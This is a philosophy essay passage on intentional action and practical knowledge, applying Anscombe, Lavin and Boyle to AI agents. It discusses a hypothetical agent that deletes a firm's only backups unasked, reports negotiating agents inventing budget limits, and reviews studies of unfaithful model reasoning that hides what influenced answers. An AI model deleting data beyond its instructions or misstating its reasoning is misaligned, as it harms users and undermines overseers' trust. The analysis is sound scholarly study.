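Analysing an action as a bodily movement plus a mental cause is an attempt to build it from simpler parts that are not actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views "additive" or "decompositional", and lists several philosophers who think the project is bound to fail. Lavin (2015), in *Action as a form of temporal unity*, offers an alternative that he thinks does not leave intentional agency unexplained.

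Lavin begins with events in general, which he thinks have a structure in time as well as a position in it. For example, a cook is making an omelette both while she cracks the eggs and while she waits for the pan to heat. This is true before any omelette exists, and it remains true even if a fire alarm interrupts her and she never finishes. Cracking the eggs and heating the pan belong together because both are for the sake of something still incomplete. Lavin concludes that an action is a distinctive kind of material process that is itself an exercise of reason, whereas on the usual view reason only causes the process.

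This would make Davidson's climber easy to classify. The slip of his hands is not a stage in anything he is doing, so we don't need to say which causal chains are the right ones. A causal theorist will object that we still need to know what makes a movement a stage in an action. The objection is fair, although causal theorists have no generally accepted account of which causal chains make a movement intentional.

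Lavin also calls the unity of an action "self-conscious", meaning that the person holds the stages together partly through knowing what she is doing. This makes his account more demanding than it may first seem. An AI agent's commands could follow one another in a sensible order without the agent having any such knowledge.

### Asking "Why?" about the deleted backups

Suppose the log shows that the agent listed the folders on the disk, compared their sizes, deleted the backup folder, checked the free space and reported that the job was done. We can then write out Anscombe's series of descriptions, starting with the narrowest.

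| What the agent is doing | What it is doing this for |
|---|---|
| Writing a certain string of tokens | To issue a delete command |
| Issuing a delete command | To delete the backups |
| Deleting the backups | To free 50 GB |
| Freeing 50 GB | To do what the employee asked |
| Doing what the employee asked | No answer in the log |

The agent's series stops at the employee's request. She may have wanted the space for a new database, but if nobody told the agent about the database, making room for it belongs only to her series. If an engineer adds that the agent does what people ask because its developers trained it to, that answers "Why?" with a cause, as we would for hiccups, and not with a further end.

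The order of means and ends also has a lower limit. The calculations behind each token are like the muscle contractions in the man's arm. They help produce the behaviour, but we wouldn't expect the agent to have a reason for each of them.

The table includes deleting the backups but not the firm's loss of its data, which was not a means to anything. The deletion would still belong to the series even if the agent later reported that it was only freeing space, since deleting the backups was how it freed the space. On this point the case is clearer than that of the man who pumps poisoned water for his wages, because he doesn't need anyone to be poisoned to get paid.

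An observer can write a table like this for almost anything, so we need a way to check that the agent's steps really have this order. We can draw one from Anscombe's condition on doing P in order that Q. Before the agent acts, we could tell it that the backups are on a separate disk, so deleting them won't free space where the employee needs it. If it accepts this and deletes them anyway, it is not deleting them to free that space. If it leaves them alone and turns to the old logs, we have some evidence that it treats deletion as a means.

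### Two experiments on persistence and strategy

The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), tested whether AI agents show the patterns of behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. They are interested in when the law should treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional, and did not set out to show that the agents have minds. But one of the patterns is sticking to an end while changing the means, so the results also bear on Anscombe's account.

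In one experiment, an agent had to build a working web server that required users to log in. While the agent worked, the test environment introduced faults, including missing software components, file permission errors, conflicts over network ports and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the faults varied at random across fifty trials. Gervais and Nay logged the agent's actions and intermediate reasoning, and measured how many approaches it tried, how long it persisted and whether it replaced the task with a different one.

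The agent did not do so in any of the fifty trials. When it gave up, it named the obstacles and did not substitute an easier task. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It completed the task more often under the most severe conditions than under mild ones. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were hopeless there, so the agent abandoned the failing tools and started again, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials that counted as giving up, it had written complete code that could not run because of the faults.

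In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence over a limited number of rounds. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, keep its options open and obtain the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template contract or a list of tactics. All one hundred negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the rounds allowed. The agents opened with extreme offers, claimed budget limits that nobody had given them and made temporary concessions to secure a wider deal.

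These results are only weak evidence that the agents acted intentionally. Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested and give no success rates, so it is hard to judge how large the difference between severe and mild conditions was. Another AI system, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Even with no change of goal in fifty trials, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 6%.

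More seriously, the experiments do not show that the agent holds on to a goal in any interesting sense. The task normally stays in the text that the model receives at every step, so an agent can stay on task without holding on to a goal in that sense. A fixed script that tried ten ways of starting a server would also stay on task. The agent's invention of new methods is more impressive, but Gervais and Nay report no trial testing whether it would drop a method when told that the method would not serve its purpose.

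The same goes for the invented budget limits. They look like means to a lower price, but a model trained on a lot of writing about negotiation might produce them simply because negotiators often say such things. To tell the difference, one would have to run negotiations in which claiming a budget limit could not lower the price and see whether the buyer still claimed one. It is also a little strange that no negotiation failed. A buyer trying to keep costs down should sometimes walk away, at least if some offers are bad, so the agents may have had a tendency to agree that didn't come from their instructions.

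### Spiders and thermostats

If an order of means and ends is enough for intentional action, too many things seem to act intentionally. A spider spins thread to build a web and builds the web to catch flies. A thermostat closes a switch, which starts the boiler, which warms the room. We can put "in order to" between the steps in both cases, yet few people would say a thermostat does anything on purpose.

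The thermostat is fairly easy to exclude. It keeps closing its switch when the boiler is broken, and nothing would count as its learning that this no longer warms the room. It also has only one method. The agent in the server experiment abandoned methods that had stopped working and devised others, so the agent is much less like a thermostat than the objection implies.

Spiders are a harder case because their behaviour is not completely fixed. A spider adjusts its web to the space available and can repair damage. *Two kinds of purposive action* may help here by distinguishing purposive behaviour that occurs because it is in fact reasonable from purposive behaviour that occurs because the agent takes it to be reasonable. The first kind can be intelligent and responsive to information even though the creature has no idea that there are reasons for it. Evolution explains why the web is suited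 to catching flies, and we needn't suppose that the spider thinks of it as a good way to catch them.

One could say the same about an AI agent, with training in place of evolution. The agent's choice of the backups might be reasonable, given its task, only because training has favoured outputs that get tasks done. Unlike the spider, though, the agent can produce text in which it compares the logs with the backups and gives a reason for its choice. If this text guides the deletion, the agent does seem to treat one option as more reasonable than the other. If the text only accompanies the deletion, the agent is closer to the spider, even if its methods are sophisticated.

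Anscombe did not think intention requires speech, since she allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention. This makes it hard to use her account to draw a sharp line just above spiders. It may be better to accept that the order of means and ends comes in degrees, with thermostats near the bottom, and that a well-designed test could show that an AI agent is much higher.

### Whose ends are they?

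Another objection is that the order in an AI agent's behaviour is real but belongs to the people who built or used the agent. A washing machine heats water to dissolve detergent, but we assume this purpose is the designer's. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for a version of this view that takes account of systems which work without supervision and adapt to circumstances.

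Popa's example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient to seek help. This choice makes sense only given the designers' aim of getting people to seek help, so we can't explain it from the program's workings alone. Any goals the program sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the designers' aim. Animals are different, according to Popa, because we can attribute survival and reproduction to them as goals even if they can't represent those goals. If scientists built artificial organisms that reproduced, the reproduction would still serve the research project's goals. Popa allows AI systems a minimal kind of agency, but one that we can understand only through the human goals behind it.

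This seems right about where many of an AI system's goals come from, but it doesn't follow that everything the system does to achieve them is someone else's action. Nobody told the agent on the server to delete the backups. If we asked the employee why she was deleting them, she would say she didn't know anyone was, so Anscombe's question would not apply to her. The vendor's engineers, who may never have heard of the firm, would say the same. The deletion is a step in the series that connects the delete command to the free space, but it isn't in any person's series. The invented budget limits in the licence negotiations are similar, since neither agent's instructions mentioned them.

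Popa can reply that these are still sub-goals that serve a human goal. But an employee who clears a disk because her manager told her to also gets her goal from someone else, and we don't conclude that her manager chose to delete the backups. If she picks them because they are quick to delete, she deletes them intentionally, even though the goal of freeing space came from her manager.

The two still differ. If we ask the human employee why she does what her manager says, she may answer that she needs the job or likes to be helpful. Anscombe thought that a chain of reasons had to end in something the person could describe as desirable in some way. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't tell us anything good about having it, we don't understand him. The AI agent's series ends with the employee's request. If we ask the agent why it carries out requests, it may well write that it likes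 to be helpful, but we can't tell from the log whether this is its reason or only the sort of thing it has learned to write.

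## Whether an AI system knows what it is doing

Anscombe held that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it without observing themselves. She called this practical knowledge. If she is right, an AI agent could issue commands in a sensible order of means and ends and still not act intentionally, because it lacked this knowledge. Researchers can't tell from a log whether an agent has it, but they have begun to test how well language models' statements about themselves match what happens inside them.

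### Knowing without observing

Anscombe thought we know our intentional actions without observation, much as we know the position of our limbs. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, explains that Anscombe's starting example was a woman sitting with her eyes shut who can say that her left knee is bent. The woman doesn't work this out from a tingle in the knee. It still counts as knowledge, and not just something she can say, because she could be wrong. Someone painting a wall yellow may look to see whether the paint is covering it, but she doesn't need to observe herself to know that she is painting a wall or to explain why.

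In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. Both pieces of paper say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. The detective should correct his record. It would be absurd for the man to correct his list to "margarine", because his mistake was in what he bought. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) discusses a similar case of Anscombe's, in which someone says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. What he says is false, so he doesn't know what he is doing, but his mistake was in pressing the button, not in judging which one he pressed.

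The detective's knowledge depends on what the man buys, whereas what the man buys depends on what he thinks he is doing. This is roughly what Anscombe meant when she wrote, following Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Philosophers disagree about what kind of cause she meant. Some think the knowledge helps produce the movements, while others think it gives them the form that makes them a particular action.

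Anscombe also imagined a man who directs the building of a house he can't see by giving orders, without receiving any reports. If the workers obey, he knows what the house is like, because his orders made it that way. Özaltun concludes that the agent is whoever settles what to do next, not the workers who carry the doors.

An AI agent is in some ways like this builder, since the model determines each step but doesn't write to the disk itself. Unlike the builder, the model gets a report after every command. This doesn't rule out practical knowledge, since people also rely on sight to decide what to do next. But it is hard to tell whether the model knows what it is doing or only learns what it did from the reports.

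### The carbon copier

Davidson thought that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. His example is a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, though he doesn't know it.

Michael Thompson replies that someone in this position would normally check the bottom sheet and keep going until he had ten copies, and he would know all along what he was doing. If the man has only one attempt, Thompson thinks pressing on the page is like buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares him to an untrained runner who manages a four-minute mile. Both philosophers think the copier's success depends too much on luck to be a good example of intentional action.

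In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) offer a case that depends less on luck. In 2003, the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, which means he got a hit in about 36% of his official attempts, against a league average of about 26%. Suppose he swings, believes that he is getting a hit, and gets one. Years of practice explain his success, so he seems to have got the hit intentionally. But he fails nearly two times in three, so his belief was too likely to be false to count as knowledge. The same is true of everyday activities, such as cracking an egg without spilling any on the counter.

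One Anscombean response is that practical knowledge concerns an action still in progress, so it doesn't depend on how the action turns out. Thompson says that an agent would have this knowledge even if a hydrogen bomb prevented her from finishing. But if Pujols would have had the same knowledge while missing the ball, it is hard to see how it could be knowledge that he is getting a hit. Özaltun, who defends Anscombe, agrees that nobody knows she is writing on a blackboard if no words are appearing.

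Carlotta Pavese suggests instead that the agent needs to know only that she is likely enough to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply that a basketball player can make a shot intentionally even if she falsely believes she has a 25% chance of making it, when she really has a 50% chance. John Schwenkler accepts that Anscombe's claim has exceptions, but thinks that acting with knowledge is the standard case and that each exception needs a special explanation.

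The baseball case seems to me too strong for the claim that we must know we are succeeding.

The cases of Pujols and the copier are consistent with a weaker condition, which Davidson accepted, that an agent must know what it is doing under some description. Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat, and the copier knows that he is writing. The condition to test for an AI agent is therefore whether it knows what it is doing under some description, not whether it can be sure of freeing 50 GB.

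### Stated reasoning and what drives the answer

Many recent language models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. In that experiment, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment on a larger scale.

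Young gave 498 questions to twelve models with publicly available weights, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the written reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a hint that they had supposedly given the same answer earlier in only 35.5%.

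These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second method, which mostly looked for telltale phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with the judge's 53.9%. This suggests that the models usually mentioned the professor but often didn't present his opinion as the reason for their answer. Young also found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit. Some of the switches may not have been caused by the hint, since a model can change its answer when the wording of a prompt changes.

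Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard test questions, and finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely.

In a different kind of mismatch, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that differed from the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues, who also used this model to study rhyming, asked it how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

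Most of this evidence concerns the causes of an answer, and Anscombe did not require people to know the causes of what they do. A woman who adds two numbers in her head doesn't know how her brain does it. Claude was right that it had been adding, even though its explanation about carrying the one was false.

The hints are harder to classify, because these experiments can't show whether a hint was a model's reason for its answer or only a cause of it. If a model chose an answer because a professor favoured it, the professor's opinion was its reason, and a model that can't tell us this doesn't know why it chose as it did. But the hint may only have nudged the model, as a jingle might nudge a shopper. In either case, the experiments give no sign that the models were wrong about what they were doing, which was answering a question.

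### How well people explain themselves

People also give false explanations of their choices. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that position could have influenced them. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

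Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite such results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) as evidence that human introspection is real but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. A model's failure to report an influence doesn't show that it acted unintentionally, since the shoppers also failed to report one and plainly chose their stockings on purpose.

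The models reported most of the hints, but this is not enough to conclude that they know themselves better than people do. The models had just read the hints, whereas a shopper would be unlikely to think that position mattered. A fairer comparison would give people the same questions and the same professor's opinion. The shoppers did at least know that they were choosing stockings, so it would be a more serious failure for an AI agent to be wrong about what it was doing than about why it was doing it.

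### Noticing a thought and meaning a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

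A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought before writing the word for it, so the model could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The injections also did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Still, it failed in most trials, and Lindsey tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

This ability is a form of self-observation, not practical knowledge. Lindsey put the thought there, so having it was not something the model did, and noticing it is more like noticing that one has hiccups. A model could notice every such thought and still not know what it was doing when it issued a command. It could also know what it was doing without noticing any of them, just as a man can know that he is making tea without monitoring his thoughts.

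Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to practical knowledge. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say the word, it usually said this was an accident. If he had injected the "bread" pattern while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Neither injecting an unrelated word nor injecting "bread" after the reply had as large an effect.

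So the model seems to determine whether a word was its own partly by checking it against its earlier state, much as the shopper checks his basket against his list, but it does this only after the word has appeared. A "bread" state also doesn't amount to an intention to say "bread", for the same reason that representing an accountant isn't intending to call someone one. The model can be fooled, but this doesn't count for much against it, since the people in the choice blindness experiments were fooled in a similar way.

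Lindsey also told models to think about something, such as aquariums, while copying out an unrelated sentence. The models represented the topic more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. This is evidence that they have some control over their internal states. Such control would matter to Shepherd and Carter, but Lindsey notes that it may not require any awareness of those states.

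### Knowledge that shapes what a model does

What a model can report about its behaviour is practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense only if it also helps to bring that behaviour about. The most relevant evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. These patterns show what the model is ready to talk about, whether or not it does.

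The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity, yet the model also uses them to reason silently. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but continued the passage in Spanish when that was its only task. The information it could report therefore guided its answers to questions but not its routine writing, which is a reason to doubt that it has practical knowledge of everything it does fluently.

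A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the patterns that the training had introduced largely undid the improvement. So what a model is ready to say about its conduct can shape that conduct. This falls short of practical knowledge, because a principle such as honesty does not describe what one is doing now, but it does meet the requirement that the knowledge be more than a record.

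Researchers could run a similar experiment on the agent in the backup case. Just before it issues the delete command, they could replace its internal pattern for "backups" with the one for "logs". If it then deleted the logs, its reportable understanding of what it was deleting would be guiding the command. If it said it was deleting logs but still deleted the backups, its report would not reflect what was guiding the command.

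### Did the agent know it was deleting the backups?

Suppose an AI agent deleted a folder called "old_data" without recognising that it contained backups. On Anscombe's view, the agent did not intentionally delete the backups, though it may have intentionally deleted the folder. Similarly, a man who doesn't know that a plank is Smith's can intentionally saw the plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

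If the agent reported only afterwards that it had deleted the backups, the report would be weak evidence that it knew what it was doing at the time. The agent could have learned of the deletion from the record of its earlier commands, as the detective learns what the man bought.

A statement the agent makes before the deletion, such as "I will remove the backups", could work like the shopping list. We could test this by secretly making the command delete a different folder. If the agent goes back and deletes the right folder, it is treating the deletion as the mistake. That would be evidence of practical knowledge, though a program that compared each result with a stored instruction could do the same. If the agent only changes its account of what it set out to do, it is treating its statement as a record.

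Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, would reject any such test. They hold that AI systems only simulate giving reasons, because systems without consciousness cannot take part in the human practice of asking for and giving reasons. But they assume without argument that AI systems lack consciousness, and it isn't obvious that practical knowledge requires consciousness. On Teichman's reading, knowing what one is doing is largely a matter of being able to say what it is without observation, where what one says could be right or wrong.

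They also argue that people who hand tasks to AI lose their own practical knowledge. The employee in the backup case would have to read the log to find out what had happened. If she had given the task to a human colleague, she could have relied on him to know what he was doing and why. If the agent has no practical knowledge, then nobody had practical knowledge of the deletion.

According to Shepherd and Carter, the agent could have freed the space intentionally even if it had no idea whether deleting the backups would free enough, as long as it succeeded through control and not luck. Anscombe's stricter followers would say it was only trying to free the space. The firm's loss isn't intentional on either view if the agent didn't realise these were the only copies. If it did realise this, it is again like the man at the pump.

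## Additive and transformative accounts of rational agency

A hungry woman walks to the fridge, and her hungry cat walks to its bowl. On an additive account, the woman wants food and goes to get it in much the same way as the cat, but she can also ask whether she should. On a transformative account, being able to ask this changes what it is for her to want and to act. Which account is right affects whether something that lacks reason could have an order of means and ends, or know what it is doing.

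### Boyle's definitions

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) calls a theory of our minds additive if it first explains perception and desire without mentioning any ability to reflect on reasons, and then adds rational thought as an independent capacity to "monitor" and "regulate" the beliefs we base on perception and the actions we base on desire. People who hold such a theory may think that this capacity makes an enormous difference to how people live. But they think that a desire, such as wanting lunch, is the same sort of thing whether or not whoever has it can also decide to fast.

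On the transformative view, which Boyle prefers, our capacities for perception and desire are "distinct in species" from those of other animals, though the same in genus (quoted in *The Intellectual Animal*, 2019). For a transformative theorist, human perception is a kind of perception in the way that red is a kind of colour. We can strip the paint from a red car and still have a car, but we can't take something away from red and be left with plain colour.

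### How reflection could interact with perception and desire

Boyle argues that additive theorists face two problems, each resembling a classic problem for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. One is the Interaction Problem of explaining how capacities that are independent of reason could interact with it in the right way. It resembles the problem Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised in 1643, when she asked Descartes how an immaterial mind could move a body.

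Suppose the woman sees rain through the window and believes that it is raining. We can spell out the problem in steps.

1. Seeing the rain is her reason for the belief. It doesn't merely set the belief off, as a blow to the head might.
2. On the additive account, we can say everything there is to say about what seeing is without mentioning reasons.
3. So all that her capacity for reflection receives is an event inside her, and she has to work out what it implies. She is like someone who notes what a barometer is doing and infers the weather from it.
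4. But she isn't reading an instrument. She believes it is raining because she sees the rain, not because she has noticed that she is in a state that rain usually causes.

Desire raises the same problem. Suppose someone wants a third glass of wine and decides that it would be a bad idea. If her desire is just a force in her, she can only resist it. Sometimes she does. But often the desire fades because she sees that she has less reason to drink the wine than she had thought, and a mere force would not fade for that reason.

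Step 3 is the doubtful one, because even if we can explain seeing without mentioning reflection, it doesn't follow that seeing gives her only an event to interpret. A map shows where the river is whether or not anyone can read it, and someone who learns to read maps can then rely on what it shows. Similarly, perception might represent rain as falling, in cats as well as people, and the woman might simply accept what it represents. Boyle's supporters could answer that a map gives a reason only to someone who takes it to be a good guide, so the woman is again like the reader of the barometer. But people trust their eyes long before they have any opinion about whether eyes are trustworthy. The Interaction Problem shows that an additive theorist must explain how perception provides something that reason can use, but it is less clear that no such explanation is possible.

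### Why the desires are one's own

Boyle's other objection, the Unity Problem, concerns what entitles a rational subject to think of the animal whose perceptions and desires he oversees as "I" rather than "it". A rider may know that her horse is hungry and control what it eats, but she doesn't say "I'm hungry" when the horse is. If reflection only monitors and regulates desires that exist independently of it, the additive theorist has to explain why a person is not in the rider's position. According to *The Intellectual Animal*, Boyle modelled both objections on Aquinas's objections to the view, which Aquinas associated with Plato, that a human being has one soul that perceives and desires and another that reasons.

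Boyle later made a similar point about belief. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, imagines an expert on international affairs who says there will soon be a third world war. When asked how she knows she believes this, she replies that her judgements are usually good evidence of her beliefs, and that she has just judged that there will be a war. Boyle says that if he heard such a report, he would want "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer".

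An additive theorist can reply that reason is not a second subject controlling the animal. The animal itself reflects, just as one person both sees and hears. This is a good answer to the question of how many subjects there are, but it leaves open how a person's desires are hers. A woman's digestion also belongs to her, and she learns about it much as her doctor does. Her desire for wine seems to be hers in a further way, since she can be asked to defend it and can change her mind about it.

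Not every desire is like this. Someone who has given up smoking may experience a craving as foreign to her, almost as an "it". Additive theorists can describe this case easily, whereas transformative theorists have to treat it as a breakdown in the usual relation between a person and her desires. The Unity Problem is most serious for anyone who models all desires on such cravings.

### McDowell and the older tradition

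The best-known recent source of the transformative view is John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell argued that a sensation involving no concepts could cause a belief but could not justify it. Since experience does justify beliefs, he concluded that experience must already involve our conceptual capacities. The Interaction Problem builds on this argument.

McDowell recognised that animals perceive without concepts, but he replied that we needn't think of ourselves as having what they have plus something else. Both we and they are sensitive to our surroundings, but our sensitivity takes a special form. He thought we acquire this form through our upbringing. A child who learns a language also learns to treat one thing as a reason for another, and this becomes second nature to her.

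Boyle's *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012) traces the view to a tradition, going back at least to Aristotle, on which reason does not just add one more power to the human mind. McLear's *Rationality* (2022) quotes Boyle's summary that rationality is rational animals' "distinctive manner of having powers" rather than a particular power. Boyle relies on a passage in which Aristotle says that what two species have in common must itself be different in each. For example, people and horses are both animals, but being an animal is something different in each. McLear points out that Aristotle is not always consistent about this, since he sometimes treats what sets a species apart as a quality of it, which need not alter the capacities it shares with other animals.

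Johann Gottfried Herder held a version of the transformative account in 1772, when he wrote that human beings differ from animals "not in levels or the addition of forces" but in how all their forces are directed. Hegel thought that thinking is present in everything human, including feeling.

### Whether animals and infants perceive

On this view, as McLear notes, there is no single sense in which a person and an ape both see the fruit hanging from a tree, or both want to eat it. Many people find this hard to believe. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk against the view, distinguishes the epistemic side of our use of perception from the reflective side. Presumably, the woman's seeing the rain can give her knowledge even if she cannot think about how it does so. The talk's main argument is that if animals do not perceive in exactly our sense, they do not perceive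 at all, and that since some animals plainly do perceive, the transformative theory is false.

Transformative theorists will say that animals can perceive without perceiving in our sense, just as red things and blue things are all coloured, but in different ways. They then have to say what a woman and her cat have in common when they both see a bird, which is difficult. If both can pick out the bird and act on where it is, this begins to look like the shared capacity with which an additive theorist starts. If they have much less in common than that, it becomes doubtful that the cat sees the bird. James Conant, whom McLear quotes, describes the form of our sensory capacity as "utterly distinct in character" from anything in the life of a nonrational animal, which leaves very little for the woman and the cat to share.

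Infants pose a different problem, because they turn into reasoners. A baby follows a ball with her eyes years before she can reflect on what she sees, and nothing obvious happens later to replace one kind of seeing with another. McDowell can say that her upbringing gradually changes how she sees. Boyle thinks that rationality is part of what a human being is, and someone who agrees can say that the baby is already a rational animal, though an immature one. McLear quotes a similar remark of Kant's, that a human being is an animal endowed with the capacity for reason who can make himself into a rational animal. This would explain why a baby differs from a kitten, but it does not show that she already sees the ball differently.

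### Skilled action

Much of what adults do is also too quick for reflection. Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, describes a baseball outfielder who has to reach a high ball before it lands. He could in principle calculate the landing spot from the ball's position and flight path, but it is simpler to run so that the ball seems to cross his visual field at a constant rate. This gets him there in time without his having to represent any physics or think about what he is doing.

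Hubert Dreyfus cited skills like this in arguing against McDowell. He thought the skills we share with animals and infants are the "ground floor" of the mind, which supports the upper floors of knowledge. In his view, McDowell over-intellectualised the mind by finding concepts on the ground floor too.

Ward replies that an unreflective skill can still be shaped by reason. He compares the additive view to a plain cupcake with chocolate frosting, and the transformative view to a cupcake with the chocolate baked in. When he and a dog called Nelly both leap for a frisbee, they use the same general kind of capacity, but it takes a different form in each. Ward thinks culture makes the difference. People grow up among others who discuss and argue about what things mean, and this changes even what they do without thinking.

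The cupcake example makes Ward's view easy to understand, but it isn't evidence that the view is true of people. Better evidence might come from a fielder who lets a foul ball drop because catching it would allow an opponent to score. He may do this at a full run, adjusting to the state of the game as smoothly as he adjusts to the wind. That looks like a skill with reasons built into it. Dreyfus could answer that the fielder thought it through in training and now has a habit. This answer is less convincing if he copes just as well with a situation nobody prepared him for.

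### Creeping rationalism

In *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, Hegarty (2025) asks whether science could explain skilled action, whereas Dreyfus's complaint is about how it works. Some transformative theorists count a capacity as rational if Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to some exercises of it. They also think that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities, because rational states of mind justify one another and science cannot capture this relation.

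Together, these claims imply that walking and breathing are rational capacities that physiology cannot completely explain, since we can ask a woman why she is walking over there or why she is holding her breath. Hegarty says that this would be surprising, and warns that rationality might extend further, to processes inside the body.

One might answer that physiology explains how the woman's legs carry her, while her reasons explain why she is going to the fridge. Conant makes a similar distinction for perception when he allows that an animal's sensory equipment might be "physiologically indistinguishable" from ours even though its sensory capacities are different. But a transformative theorist still has to say which capacities reason transforms, and answering "the rational ones" doesn't help. Hegarty argues that the initially promising ways of drawing this limit are either circular or incompatible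 with the core of the theory. An additive theorist avoids the problem because she thinks walking is the same capacity in any animal and reason only helps to decide where to go. A transformative theorist who doesn't use "Why?" to pick out rational capacities also avoids it.

### Kant and a moderate version

Several philosophers attribute the transformative view to Kant, and McLear thinks they are mistaken, at least about the version that Boyle holds. He accepts much of their evidence, such as that Kant placed human beings and other animals in one genus as distinct species. But he thinks this leaves open how reason changes us. He divides the view that he finds in Boyle, Herder and Hegel into three claims:

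- Reason is not simply added to an independent stock of other capacities.
- Every essential animal capacity of a rational being is either itself rational or depends on reason for being the capacity it is.
- Having reason affects when the other capacities operate and what their content is.

McLear argues that one can accept the other two claims without accepting that reason determines which capacities these are. On this moderate version, the woman has the same capacity for hunger as her cat, but because she can reason, she gets hungry at different times and for different things. McLear thinks Kant held this view, and that for Kant reason has its effect through our control of attention. A woman who turns from the smell of bread to her book changes what she perceives, and perhaps what she wants, without acquiring a new kind of capacity for smell.

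*A Plea for Transformative Rationality in Kant* defends the stronger reading, partly on the ground that motives can conflict only if reason has radically transformed the sensible causes of action. The idea seems to be that someone torn between fear and a promise is weighing two considerations, and fear could not be a consideration if it were only a causal force.

McLear's moderate version can probably allow for this, because it lets reason affect the content of her fear. Boyle's objections also don't obviously apply to it, since they are aimed at capacities that are independent of reason. But if reason can change what the woman fears, when she fears it and what counts for her as a danger, a defender of this version has to explain why this is still the capacity that her cat has.

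### Reflection in Boyle's later work

Boyle's position has since become less purely transformative. Roessler finds a "striking 'additive' element" in Boyle's recent work, including *Transparency and Reflection* (2024). Boyle now holds that an implicit awareness of our own attitudes and actions is essential to the human mind, while the capacity to reflect on them is a further accomplishment. Roessler adapts an example from Sartre in which a man is absorbed in counting his cigarettes and isn't thinking about himself. If someone asks what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting them.

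Boyle holds that someone can be implicitly aware of believing something before she has the concept of belief. This allows him to say that children and skilled athletes can be rational without being reflective. Roessler thinks it leads to a dilemma. If her awareness is knowledge that she believes something, she needs the concept she is supposed to lack. If it is some other kind of awareness, it looks like evidence from which she later finds out what she believes, so she is again learning about her own mind as a biographer would.

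Roessler avoids the dilemma by giving up the claim that implicit awareness requires no such concepts. The man was aware of counting in the sense that he could say what he was doing without observing himself, and nothing was preventing him from saying it. Roessler follows Anscombe in treating this ability as part of the capacity for intentional action rather than as a separate device for reporting on what one does. But his view makes acting intentionally more demanding. It might exclude a toddler who hides a shoe on purpose before she can describe what she is doing, even to herself.

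### Anscombe's stalking cat

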